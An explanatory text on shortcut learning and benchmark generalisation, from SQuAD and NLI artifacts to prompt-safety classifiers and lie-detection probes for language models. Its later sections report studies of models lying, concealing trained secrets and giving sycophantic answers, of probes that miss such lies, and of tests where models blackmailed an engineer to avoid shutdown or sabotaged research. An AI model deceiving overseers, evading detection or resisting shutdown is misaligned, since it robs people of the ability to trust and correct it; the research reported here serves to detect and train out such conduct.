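The trend can even reverse. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of several networks on the same slides, varying the random starting point and the length of training. Within almost every network, versions that did better on the familiar hospitals did worse on the new one. The pattern was much clearer when they trained sets of classifiers to rely on different features. They also found inverse relations,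 to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets.

They attribute this to a feature that predicts the right answer in the old data but is misleading in the new. A model that relies on it more scores higher on the old data and lower on the new, so a developer who selects models by their old score will discard the ones that do best on the new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, add that noisy data combined with irrelevant or shortcut features can be enough to reverse the trend.

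Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such cases because they compared too narrow a range of models. When they pooled their own networks and kept only those trained for a fixed time, the inverse pattern disappeared. This could also apply to SQuAD, because developers had tried to maximise the SQuAD score of every model on the leaderboard. They would have had little reason to submit a model that scored two points lower on SQuAD but ten points higher on Reddit.

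The trend varies across language tasks. *GLUE-X* (2022) reports a linear relation overall, but an extremely weak one for MRPC and QQP, which ask whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing. In chemistry, *BOOM* (2025) found that models that predicted the properties of familiar molecules badly also did badly on unfamiliar ones, but models that did well on familiar molecules did not always do well on unfamiliar ones.

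In one case in *OODBench* (2026), a model that interprets images and text together scored 87.8% on in-distribution items but only 47.2% on out-of-distribution ones, where guessing would score 50%. A score below chance suggests that the items steered the model toward wrong answers, so the size of the drop may depend heavily on how the items were chosen.

A model that does well on one new dataset may not do well on the next either. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, on language inference and repeatedly tested them on seven other datasets during training. They removed the part of each score that the in-distribution score could predict, then asked whether a model that did better than predicted on one dataset also did so on another. The correlation was sometimes positive and sometimes negative,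 with no consistent pattern across models. The largest OPT model, trained on one inference dataset, scored 86.0% on a second and 49.7% on a third, PAWS, where guessing would score 50%. These results are compatible with the linear trend, because the method subtracts it. They describe how models with the same in-distribution score differ on new datasets.

Models with little or no training on SQuAD depart most clearly from the SQuAD trend. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested more than 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other datasets, including the four from Miller and colleagues and several whose questions came from quite different procedures. Models fully fine-tuned on SQuAD followed one trend, whatever their architecture or size, and two training methods meant to increase robustness did not raise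 models above it. Models given only a few SQuAD examples in their prompt, or none, were well above it. The best of these trailed the best fine-tuned model by more than ten points on SQuAD but roughly equalled it on the other datasets.

Those two groups also differed in size and earlier training, so the comparison alone cannot show that training on SQuAD caused the difference. A second experiment provides stronger evidence. Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-style models on between 16 and 1,024 SQuAD examples and found that the models' advantage over the trend shrank as the number of examples grew. Some of what a model learns from SQuAD evidently helps more on SQuAD than elsewhere.

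## Language inference solved from half the input

MNLI, the dataset that Sulem and colleagues used for extra training, is a test of language inference. Given a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, a model decides whether the premise entails (implies) the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral. Another standard test is SNLI, a Stanford collection of about 570,000 pairs whose premises are captions of photographs on Flickr. MNLI's premises come from a range of speech and writing, including fiction, letters and telephone calls.

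For both datasets, crowdworkers read each premise and wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true given the premise, one that might be true, and one that was definitely not true. SNLI's instructions gave the example premise "Two dogs are running through a field", with the hypotheses "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction).

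Workers found quick ways to write the hypotheses, and these left traces in the wording. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reports that entailed hypotheses tend to use general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors". Neutral hypotheses often add a detail, such as an adjective ("tall", "sad") or a purpose. Contradictions often contain a negation ("nobody", "no", "never") or an activity that rules out most others, such as sleeping. The word "cat" is also associated with contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. The example in the instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since it contains both "animals" and "outdoors". SQuAD 2.0's workers similarly tended to use "never" to make a question unanswerable.

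### What the hypothesis gives away

If these habits are strong enough, a model can often guess the label without the premise. Two groups tested this in 2018 by training classifiers on the hypotheses alone. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple program that counts single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a recurrent network, which also uses word order. The table gives accuracy in per cent. MNLI's "matched" items come from the same genres as its training data, and its "mismatched" items come from other genres.

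| Dataset | Always the most common label | fastText | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MNLI, matched | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

Both classifiers learned from the hypotheses in SNLI's training set and correctly labeled about two thirds of those in its held-out test set. If the patterns had existed only in the training data, the classifiers would have scored about 34%. The partial-input test therefore measures a bias that the training and test sets share. The 2018 SQuAD paper did not measure this kind of bias.

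The score comes from many weak clues. In the SNLI hypotheses that Poliak and colleagues counted, "nobody" occurred only 52 times but always marked a contradiction, and "sleeping" occurred 108 times and marked a contradiction in 88% of them. Length is also a clue, since about half of SNLI's hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

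A high partial-input score isn't always due to an artifact. Poliak and colleagues tested a network on ten datasets, giving it only the hypotheses, and on six of them it beat always guessing the most common label. Relative to that baseline, the gains were largest on SNLI and MNLI, the only two datasets for which workers had written the hypotheses. But the network also scored 86.6%, against a baseline of 65.4%, on a dataset about the properties of people and things in a described event. There it could tell that "Experts were sentient" was probably true and "The campaign was sentient" false, which is knowledge about the world.

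### Whether full models use the clues

Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into "Easy" items, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "Hard" items, which it had got wrong. They then tested three leading models that received both sentences. The best, DIIN, scored 93.4% on SNLI's Easy items and 72.7% on its Hard ones. On MNLI's matched items, it scored 87.6% on Easy and 64.1% on Hard.

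They concluded that such models rely heavily on annotation artifacts, but the scores support a weaker claim. A model that used only fastText's clues would get every Hard item wrong, because the clues in those items point to the wrong label. DIIN got almost three quarters of SNLI's Hard items right, so it must have used the premise. Some Hard items may also be ambiguous or mislabelled, which can't be checked without human scores on the two subsets, and none are available.

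Deleting the Easy items would not solve the problem. If a dataset's makers removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would remain mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, and a model could learn that "no" rules out contradiction.

### HANS and the overlap rule

Some shortcuts use both sentences, so a hypothesis-only classifier can't detect them. In SNLI, for example, Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses, presumably because workers often wrote an entailment by deleting words from the premise.

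McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted the pairs in MNLI's training set in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The label was entailment in 2,158 cases and something else in 261. A model that always answers "entailment" for these pairs is right 89% of the time, close to the 90% in the invented example of the first date in a passage. About half the exceptions have a negation only in the premise, as when the premise is "I don't care" and the hypothesis is "I care", and a second shortcut can handle those.

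The HANS test set was built to separate word overlap from entailment. It contains 30,000 pairs from 30 sentence templates. In every pair the hypothesis uses only words from the premise, but only half the pairs are entailments. The vocabulary is simple, and the nouns and verbs combine freely, so a model can't reject a hypothesis for being implausible. HANS targets three versions of the rule that overlap means entailment. The table gives an example where each version fails, along with BERT's accuracy after training on MNLI.

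| Rule: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is | Pair for which the rule fails | BERT, entailed pairs | BERT, other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| made of words from the premise | The doctors visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctors. | 95% | 16% |
| an unbroken run of words from the premise | The senator near the lawyer danced. / The lawyer danced. | 99% | 4% |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. / The actor slept. | 98% | 16% |

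BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set, and three older models scored between 67% and 77%. The older models did even worse than BERT on nearly all the pairs where the rules fail, and none exceeded 11% on those pairs.

When models lost points on Reddit and Amazon text, the cause was unclear because the new text might simply have been harder. If BERT had struggled on HANS only because the sentences were unfamiliar, its accuracy should have fallen on both entailed and non-entailed pairs. Instead, it was nearly perfect on the entailed pairs, where the rule gave the right answer, and scored far below the 50% expected from guessing on the others. Crowdworkers found HANS harder than MNLI, but they had similar accuracy on both kinds of pair, with 75% on the entailed pairs and 77% on the others. Three linguists averaged 97%.

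BERT could learn the distinction. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to the training data, it scored 100% on every part of HANS. This result has the same weakness as retraining on AddSent, because the training and test pairs came from the same templates. When they withheld some templates from training, BERT did well on several of them but scored 0% on entailed pairs with a passive premise. It had trained on many non-entailed pairs with passive premises, and had probably learned that a passive premise rules out entailment. On comparisons from another dataset ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog"), the added training raised accuracy on short non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73%, but on long ones only from 26% to 33%.

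### One hundred training runs

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained copy of BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and the random order of the training examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
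| MNLI | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| HANS, word overlap, entailed | 93 | 96 | 98 |
| HANS, word overlap, not entailed | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| Of these, subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Of these, with a prepositional phrase | 4 | 41 | 76 |

The MNLI scores come from 9,815 held-out items. By the usual formula, each score has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 points either way, so all 100 scores span a range narrower than any one score's interval. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the items. Judging by these results, the 100 models appear interchangeable.

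On HANS, the worst run answered "entailment" for almost every overlapping pair. The best run got 55% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right, and every run got at least 93% of the entailed ones right. The best run therefore averaged at least 74% over the two kinds, while a model that always answers "entailment" would average 50%. This shows that the best run wasn't just guessing and had learned to make some use of word order.

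This is stronger evidence than any of the SQuAD experiments that held-out scores can't be used to distinguish a shortcut from the ability it imitates. All 100 models had the same architecture, pretraining and training examples, and took the same two tests, so neither these factors nor the difficulty of HANS can explain why some did so much better on it than others. The models differed in how much they relied on word overlap, but their MNLI scores didn't reflect this difference. No run fully mastered the overlap pairs, though, so the experiment compares models that relied heavily on the shortcut with models that relied on it less.

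The two kinds of model also differ internally. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of the same 100 models, in which Juneja and colleagues found that the models that did well on the overlap pairs and those that failed lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. This means that gradually changing the weights of one kind into those of the other produces models with higher error along the way.

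BERT's 16% on non-entailed overlap pairs in the first HANS result is well within the experiment's range of 5% to 55%, so another run of the same architecture could have scored much higher or lower.

### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe this problem more generally as underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models with equally good held-out scores. This matters when the models behave differently on other data, because which one the procedure returns is arbitrary.

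They distinguish this from a structural conflict, in which a model must use the shortcut to get the best possible held-out score. The invented date-finding model is an example, because it scores higher on the benchmark than the model that reads the passage. In an underspecified case the two would tie, and a developer could have the better model without losing any benchmark score but would be unable to recognise it.

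D'Amour and colleagues repeated the BERT experiment with a larger version of the model and also varied the pretraining, using five random seeds. They then fine-tuned each of the five pretrained models on MNLI 20 times. MNLI scores ranged only from 83.4% to 84.4%. The rank correlation between MNLI and HANS scores was 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.27, so choosing the model with the best MNLI score would have been about as useful for finding the best one on HANS as choosing at random. HANS scores were also a poor guide to performance on other stress tests, such as those with misspellings or irrelevant negations. Some differences between models came from the pretraining seed, before the models had trained on any inference data.

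The low correlation is consistent with the tight linear trends that Miller and colleagues found on SQuAD. Their models differed by tens of points on the original test, while the models here differ by one point, much of it noise. A held-out score can separate a weak model from a strong one and still be useless for choosing among models that are almost tied, which is often the choice a developer faces.

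D'Amour and colleagues found underspecification in every application they studied, including medical imaging and predicting kidney injury from health records. They recommend testing directly for any behaviour that the held-out score doesn't guarantee, and repeating the test over several random seeds before drawing conclusions about an architecture.

MNLI may also contain some structural conflict. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI after ordinary training and 9.5% on HANS's non-entailed overlap pairs. A training method that discouraged it from using known shortcuts raised the HANS figure to 54.3%, on average over three runs, but lowered the MNLI score to 83.7%. A developer who chose between the models by MNLI score would have kept the first one. The improved HANS figure varied between runs, with a spread of 18.9 points either side of the average.

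### Larger models

*Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, the largest with 405 billion parameters. All six did poorly on HANS with no examples in the prompt. Even one example raised accuracy sharply, and larger models did better than smaller ones. The best models reached 80% to 90% on some of the study's five inference benchmarks. They did substantially better on HANS than on the hardest benchmark, Adversarial NLI (ANLI), where no model exceeded 70%. Contamination is an unlikely explanation for the HANS results, since a search of the training data for two similar models found almost no text from HANS.

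These scores aren't directly comparable with BERT's. The larger models had not been fine-tuned on MNLI, where BERT could have learned the overlap rule. Their prompts also contained examples from the benchmarks' own data, and HANS has only 30 templates.

Madaan and colleagues also examined 40 of the largest model's errors on MNLI and found some ambiguity in every one. In one pair, the premise is "I thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's", and the hypothesis is that the speaker expected to like Liddy's campaign the best. MNLI's label is neutral, but 66 of 100 people chose entailment. All 100 BERT runs also missed the official label. As scores approach their ceiling, differences between models may depend partly on how well they predict the official label where people disagree.

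MNLI's own clues still help current models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from the test items, which makes many of them impossible for a person to label. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

$$R = 100 \times \frac{s_{\text{without nouns}} - c}{s_{\text{original}} - c}$$

Here $s$ is accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 33.3% with three labels. GPT-4o scored 81.5% on the original MNLI items and about 60% without nouns, so its $R$ was 56. On ANLI, where workers wrote hypotheses to fool strong models, its $R$ was 26. Every system that answered directly, including a fine-tuned RoBERTa, kept 36% to 72% of its advantage over guessing on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. According to *Adversarial NLI* (2019), hypothesis-only models also do well on MNLI and poorly on ANLI.

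The models might have recognised MNLI items from their training data even without the nouns. But when Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched one model family's public training data, they found about 70% of the premises from ANLI's first two rounds and only 21% of MNLI's, the opposite of what one would expect if recognition explained the results. They also had two other language models write new items from text published after 1 September 2026. Some items followed MNLI's instructions and examples, while others avoided known clues such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers checked the labels, leaving 168 MNLI-style items and 148 that avoided the clues. With the nouns deleted, all eight language models kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style items. When the researchers deleted function words such as "not" instead, the difference reversed, as expected if those words had been supplying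 the clues.

Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept 43% of its advantage on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. One such model and 400 items per task are too few to conclude that reasoning removes the dependence on clues.

### Which correlations count as bias

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis treat negation in a contradiction as a clue that a fair test should avoid. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) go further in *Competency Problems*, arguing that no single word in a test of language understanding should carry any information about the label, because context can always change the word's effect. For example, "amazing" is common in favourable film reviews, but it can also follow "not" or be sarcastic.

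They use a simple model to describe how biased writing produces such correlations. Suppose there are two labels, and a word is equally common under both. An author thinks of examples at random but, whenever the word comes up with a negative label, discards the example with probability $r$ and tries again. All the positive examples containing the word survive, along with a share $1-r$ of the negative ones, so the probability that an example with the word is positive becomes

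$$\frac{1}{1+(1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

If the author discards half the negative examples, the word appears with a positive label two thirds of the time. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change this proportion, and a held-out set from the same author shares it.

More data makes a bias easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues tested whether each of SNLI's 28,000 words appears with any label more or less often than the one-in-three rate expected by chance, with a strict correction for running so many tests. By their formula, a word that occurs 100 times must appear with one label about 57% of the time to count as an artifact, but for a word that occurs 10,000 times, 36% is enough. The test flagged very many words, including "for" and "to". Some of these departures from chance are tiny, so a long list of artifacts doesn't mean that a model gains much from them.

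Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that many such correlations involve no bias. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with a positive label. Changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the sentiment alone, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. Other reviewers might dislike pizza, but they would be unlikely to use "amazing" as an insult. Eisenstein regards the correlation with "pizza" as the dangerous kind, because it can disappear or reverse with a new group of reviewers.

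The requirement that no word predict the label is also very hard to meet. Suppose positive and negative reviews are equally common, and a tenth of each use a negation, such as "wasn't awful" or "wasn't great". Then 90% of the reviews containing "great" are positive, because people usually don't negate adjectives. "Great" would be uninformative only if reviewers wrote "wasn't great" as often as "was great".

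Part of the disagreement is about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that a system for sorting real reviews should use the word "amazing". Their rule is for tests of whether a model understands how words combine, where a model shouldn't be able to score well by ignoring the combination. Eisenstein's objection still applies to anyone who uses the rule to predict which correlations will fail on new data. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) makes the related point that many features researchers call spurious affect the label in some contexts, so a model that ignored them completely would make mistakes.

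Negation in language inference is such a feature, since adding "not" to a hypothesis can turn an entailment into a contradiction. Eisenstein acknowledges that neither definition explains why researchers object when a model relies on "not" but not when it relies on "great". Knowing how the data was produced helps explain the objection to "not". *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation words correlate with contradictions in crowdsourced inference data but not in text produced under more natural conditions. The correlation therefore comes from how crowd workers wrote contradictions, and a model that relies on it will do worse on text that wasn't written for a dataset.

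## Safety classifiers and alignment training

Some developers screen the prompts sent to a language model with a classifier that labels each one malicious or benign. To train it, they usually combine many public datasets, some of malicious prompts and others of ordinary text such as office emails. The general look of a dataset's text can then give away the label, as single words did in MNLI. For example, nearly all the emails are benign, so the classifier can label a text benign because it looks like an email.

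In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), of the security company Zenity, measured how far this inflates the test scores of classifiers called linear probes. As a language model processes a prompt, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in one of these lists by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results to get a score.

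### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and took activations from four models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and two sizes of Qwen-3.5. Fomin tested the probes in three ways.

- Five-fold cross-validation splits all the prompts at random into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has served as the test.
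- Official test splits are the separate test sets that the makers of six of the datasets had published.
- Leave-one-dataset-out trains on all the datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each. Fomin merged two near-identical datasets for this test, which left 17.

The first two methods test on in-distribution prompts, and the third on out-of-distribution ones.

The main score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation, 0.997 on the official test splits and 0.912 with leave-one-dataset-out. The classifier therefore misordered about one pair in 250 when it had trained on prompts from the same datasets, and about one in 11 when it had not.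 Across the four models, the AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165 from cross-validation to leave-one-dataset-out.

The loss varied a good deal between datasets. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the six with official test splits.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Official test split | Dataset left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50 | 94.5 | 69.1 |
| mosscap | 100 | 99.5 | 79.4 |
| qualifire | 40 | 95.8 | 77.8 |
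| enron | 0 | 99.2 | 82.6 |
| deepset | 37 | 80.2 | 77.7 |
| safeguard | 30 | 97.9 | 96.7 |

The two accuracy columns come from different samples of each dataset, so small differences between them mean little. Results also depended on the language model. When Fomin left out InjecAgent, a dataset of 1,054 malicious prompts, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of them and the probe on the smaller Qwen model detected none.

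### Recognising the dataset

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones. In these eleven, which hold 61% of all the prompts, recognising the dataset is enough to know the label.

Based on the sizes of the datasets, a program that only identified each prompt's dataset, and scored the prompt by the share of malicious prompts in that dataset, would have an AUC of about 0.97. That is well above the 0.912 that Fomin's probe scored on unseen datasets, although the program would have no information about what makes a prompt malicious.

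Fomin trained a second classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. This classifier used the output of a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a model's activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept, such as role-play. With the raw activations instead, accuracy was 89.1%.

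To find out how much the malicious-prompt classifier relied on particular datasets, Fomin compared each feature's weight before and after leaving out a dataset:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ after training on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight after training without dataset $i$. If $r_j$ is near 1, the feature matters about equally whichever dataset is missing. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if it lost at least half its weight when at least one dataset was left out. By this measure, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 44% for Gemma-3-27B. The Llama figure ranges from 14% to 56% with stricter or looser cut-offs. The measure detects dependence on a dataset, which isn't always a fault. A feature that responds to a real kind of attack would also lose its weight if only one dataset contained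 that attack.

Single-class datasets can't fully explain the drop in accuracy. On five datasets that mix malicious and benign prompts, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower with leave-one-dataset-out evaluation than with cross-validation. This figure excludes a sixth mixed dataset, BIPIA, which is 95% malicious. In a mixed dataset, the cross-validated probe has to tell the two classes apart, but it can do so with patterns that hold only in that dataset.

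A classifier may also score lower for the less troubling reason that the dataset left out of training contained the only good examples of some kind of prompt. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of direct requests for harmful content. When Fomin left out one at a time, the probe caught 71.1% of their prompts, but when both were left out, it caught 44.6%. Training on at least one of the datasets evidently helped the probe with the other. A classifier that used no shortcuts could show the same pattern.

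Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Removing the 14 shortcut features found for Llama changed the average AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much the same information. Seven standard remedies, including reweighting the datasets and penalising the classifier for information that identifies them, changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset gave the worst result, while deleting 16 random directions barely reduced accuracy. The information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to overlap with information the probe needs.

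Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, give more direct evidence of shortcuts. They trained probes on one malicious and one benign dataset, so any difference between the two datasets predicted the label. In-distribution accuracy was above 98%. On new malicious datasets it was far lower, and in the worst cases the probes missed nearly every malicious prompt. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases also scored above 95% in-distribution in most cases, so a high in-distribution score doesn't require much understanding.

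They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so that a request for instructions to make a weapon might become a request for instructions to make bread. The probes still labelled 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts malicious. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless prompts from two of the datasets, the probes wrongly flagged at most 17% of them. The probes had therefore relied heavily on phrasing.

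More varied training data improves detection. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probes that Wang and colleagues trained on a single malicious dataset caught between 7.5% and 29.0% of HarmBench prompts. Fomin's probe, trained on every dataset except HarmBench, caught 42.8%.

### Pooling scores from different classifiers

The leave-one-dataset-out AUC of 0.912 pools scores from 17 classifiers, each trained without one of the datasets, and pooling could lower the AUC. Suppose one classifier scores a malicious prompt 0.4 and a benign prompt 0.2, while another scores its malicious prompt 0.9 and its benign prompt 0.6. Each classifier ranks its own prompts perfectly. But when the scores are pooled, the first classifier's malicious prompt ranks below the second's benign prompt, so one of the four malicious-benign pairs is in the wrong order and the AUC is 0.75.

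Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues (2018), in *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis*, warn that this kind of pooling can bias AUC badly in either direction. Fomin's design is very exposed to this bias because, based on the dataset sizes, about 98% of malicious-benign prompt pairs come from two different datasets, so nearly every comparison is between scores from two different classifiers. Cross-validation also pools scores from several classifiers, but random splits give them almost the same training data.

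One form of this bias always lowers the score. Leaving out a malicious example makes the remaining training data slightly more benign, so the classifier leans towards "benign" when the right answer is "malicious". *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) reports that this effect reduced the average AUC of a logistic regression on random data to 0.23, where a fair test would give 0.5. In Fomin's collection, 41% of the training prompts are malicious when mosscap is left out, and 52% when the Enron emails are left out. But Fomin weighted the examples so that the two classes counted equally in training, which should remove most of this effect.

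The classifiers also differed in their best threshold for calling a prompt malicious, which ranged from 0.01 when some datasets were left out to 0.73 when another was. Their scores were therefore not on a common scale, and pooling them probably lowered the AUC somewhat.

Results within a single dataset avoid the pooling problem, because all the scores come from one classifier. Within the six mixed datasets, the leave-one-dataset-out AUC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994, but Fomin does not report cross-validated AUCs for the same datasets, so these figures can't show how much was lost. The accuracy figures for jayavibhav do show a loss, from 94.5% to 69.1%. The usual threshold of 0.5 gave an F1 (here the balance of precision and recall in detecting malicious prompts) less than a point below that of the best threshold. Pooling therefore can't explain the drop of about 25 points, and the choice of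 threshold explains little of it.

On BIPIA, by contrast, a threshold of 0.5 gave an F1 17 points lower than the best threshold did, so much of the error came from a shift in the scores rather than poor ranking. The 8.4-point drop in pooled AUC for Llama therefore shouldn't be read purely as a loss of ranking ability. A shift in the scores is still a failure for someone using the classifier, because they have to choose the threshold before they have labelled examples of the new prompts.

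### Probes for deception

Researchers also train probes to detect when a language model is lying, which usually means stating something it believes to be false. They take a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt encourages it to lie. The easiest way to collect lies is to instruct a model to deceive, but this creates a shortcut because a probe may detect the instruction instead of the lie.

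In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes on replies from four language models told either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The average AUC was 0.99 on held-out statements with the same kinds of instruction, but 0.67 on other kinds of lie. In one test of these other kinds, where the model chose a different answer from its usual one under pressure, probes on two of the models did no better than guessing. More training data improved the in-distribution score but slightly lowered the average score on new kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes were adapting to features of the training set, possibly including the instruction to deceive.

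A probe can even do worse than chance. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.12 for a probe on cases where Llama-3.3-70B denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question. The probe usually ranked the honest replies as more deceptive than the lies. A probe trained the same way on a different layer ranked these cases well, but even a good score would be hard to interpret, because 125 of the 139 lies were statements like "I do not know the answer". A rule that flags every such denial has an AUC of 0.916 without using the activations.

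von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested for particular shortcuts by reversing them. In one test, the model receives a sum and an instruction to put the answer in square brackets. The right answer comes in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets, so the true reply is the disobedient one. Nearly all the earlier probes they tested scored between 0.03 and 0.39, which suggests that they had confused truth with obedience. The one exception scored 0.956 here but 0.000 on another of the tests.

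They then trained a probe on data that included instructions to give the wrong answer, so that obedience no longer predicted truth. It scored 1.000 on this test and two similar ones, which they note is unsurprising because they designed the training data to break the same correlations. Its score of 0.976 on replies from a model playing characters such as a flat-earther is stronger evidence for the probe, since the best earlier probe scored 0.901. But on Gemma 4, an earlier probe passed all three shortcut tests almost perfectly and scored only 0.171 on the role-play replies, so there must be other shortcuts that the tests don't cover.

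Probes do sometimes transfer to kinds of data they weren't trained on. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on one of five kinds of truth, such as facts about the world, logic or fiction, worked well on the other four. They failed on sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user, with an AUC of about 0.55. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, but this in-distribution result doesn't show how it would do on a kind of lie missing from its training.

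Al Zami and colleagues ran that harder test on Llama-3.3-70B, training a probe on every dataset but one. The average AUC was about 0.92, excluding the set of false denials. Restricting probes to a few broad patterns in the activations may also help. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026), this recovered 78% of the lost performance on one new dataset and 25% on another. The directions the original probes weighted heavily seemed to encode surface features of their training source.

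Prompt format can make a probe's transfer look worse or better than it is. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) argues that some reported failures of transfer between truth and sycophancy probes arose because the two datasets used different prompt formats. With identical templates, and probes limited to what the two tasks share, transfer reached 0.83 on one model. The probe in *Rift* (2026) transferred between geography, science and history with an AUC of 1.000, but every lie came from a prompt that began with an invitation to play a fiction game, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question. The probe could therefore have used the prompt format to separate lies from honest answers in all three subjects.

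A probe trained on lies told under a wide range of instructions may still miss lies that a model tells because of its training. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute trained models to conceal a habit or a piece of knowledge, and kept only replies in which the model's written reasoning revealed the truth. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a probe's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest replies, for which guessing would score 0.50. The score fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52 on the trained models for one type of probe, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for another.

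The first probe was also close to chance when the researchers instructed a model to keep one of the same secrets, so it had trouble with this kind of lie whether the model was trained or instructed to tell it. The second probe scored well on the instructed version, at 0.85, which makes its drop better evidence that lies instilled by training are harder to detect. Part of the loss came from the threshold, as with Fomin's classifiers, since the first probe's AUC fell less sharply, from 0.91 to 0.75.

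### Training Claude on cases like the test

Developers face the same difficulty when they train a model to behave well as when they train a classifier to detect bad behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which its Claude models and others faced a fictional dilemma at work and sometimes did something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training Anthropic's older models not to do this. These models had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the tests, so they could not have learned about the tests during that training.

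The researchers first generated thousands of dilemmas similar to those in three tests, for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on replies in which the assistant did nothing wrong, and also tried replies that explained the ethical reasons for the choice. They then trained it on a quite different dataset, in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour across the three tests. A token is a word or part of a word.

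| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
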